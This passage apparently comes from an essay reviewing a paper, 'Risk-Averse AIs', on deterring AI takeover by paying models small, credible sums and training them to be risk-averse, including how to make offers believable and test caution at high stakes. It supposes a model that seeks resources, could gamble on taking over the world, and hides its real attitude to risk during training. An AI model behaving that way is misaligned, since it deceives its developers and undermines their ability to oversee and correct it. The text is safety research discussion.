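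Kolt's warning against training models to pursue money applies here. *Risk-Averse AIs* concedes that it might be better to build systems that don't care about resources at all. But it expects training to reinforce a drive for resources anyway, because so many tasks require them, and it proposes shaping that drive rather than hoping to avoid it.

The proposal also requires the system to believe the offer. Developers control almost everything a model reads, and they and their users often test models with fictional offers, so a model has good reason to doubt a real one. The paper proposes making real payments, keeping a public record of them and setting aside a channel that never carries false offers. Small payments help because a developer can make many of them and has little to gain by not paying.

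The hardest step is making a system risk-averse in the situations that matter. Developers can train it on choices between real sums of money, such as $4 for certain against an even chance of $10. They can also check whether a system trained on prizes below $1,000 makes similar choices at $100,000, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. The paper cites early experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. A model that already had large ambitions could also hide its real attitude to risk during training. Paying it 10 cents a day would then not satisfy it if it would accept nothing less than half the universe.
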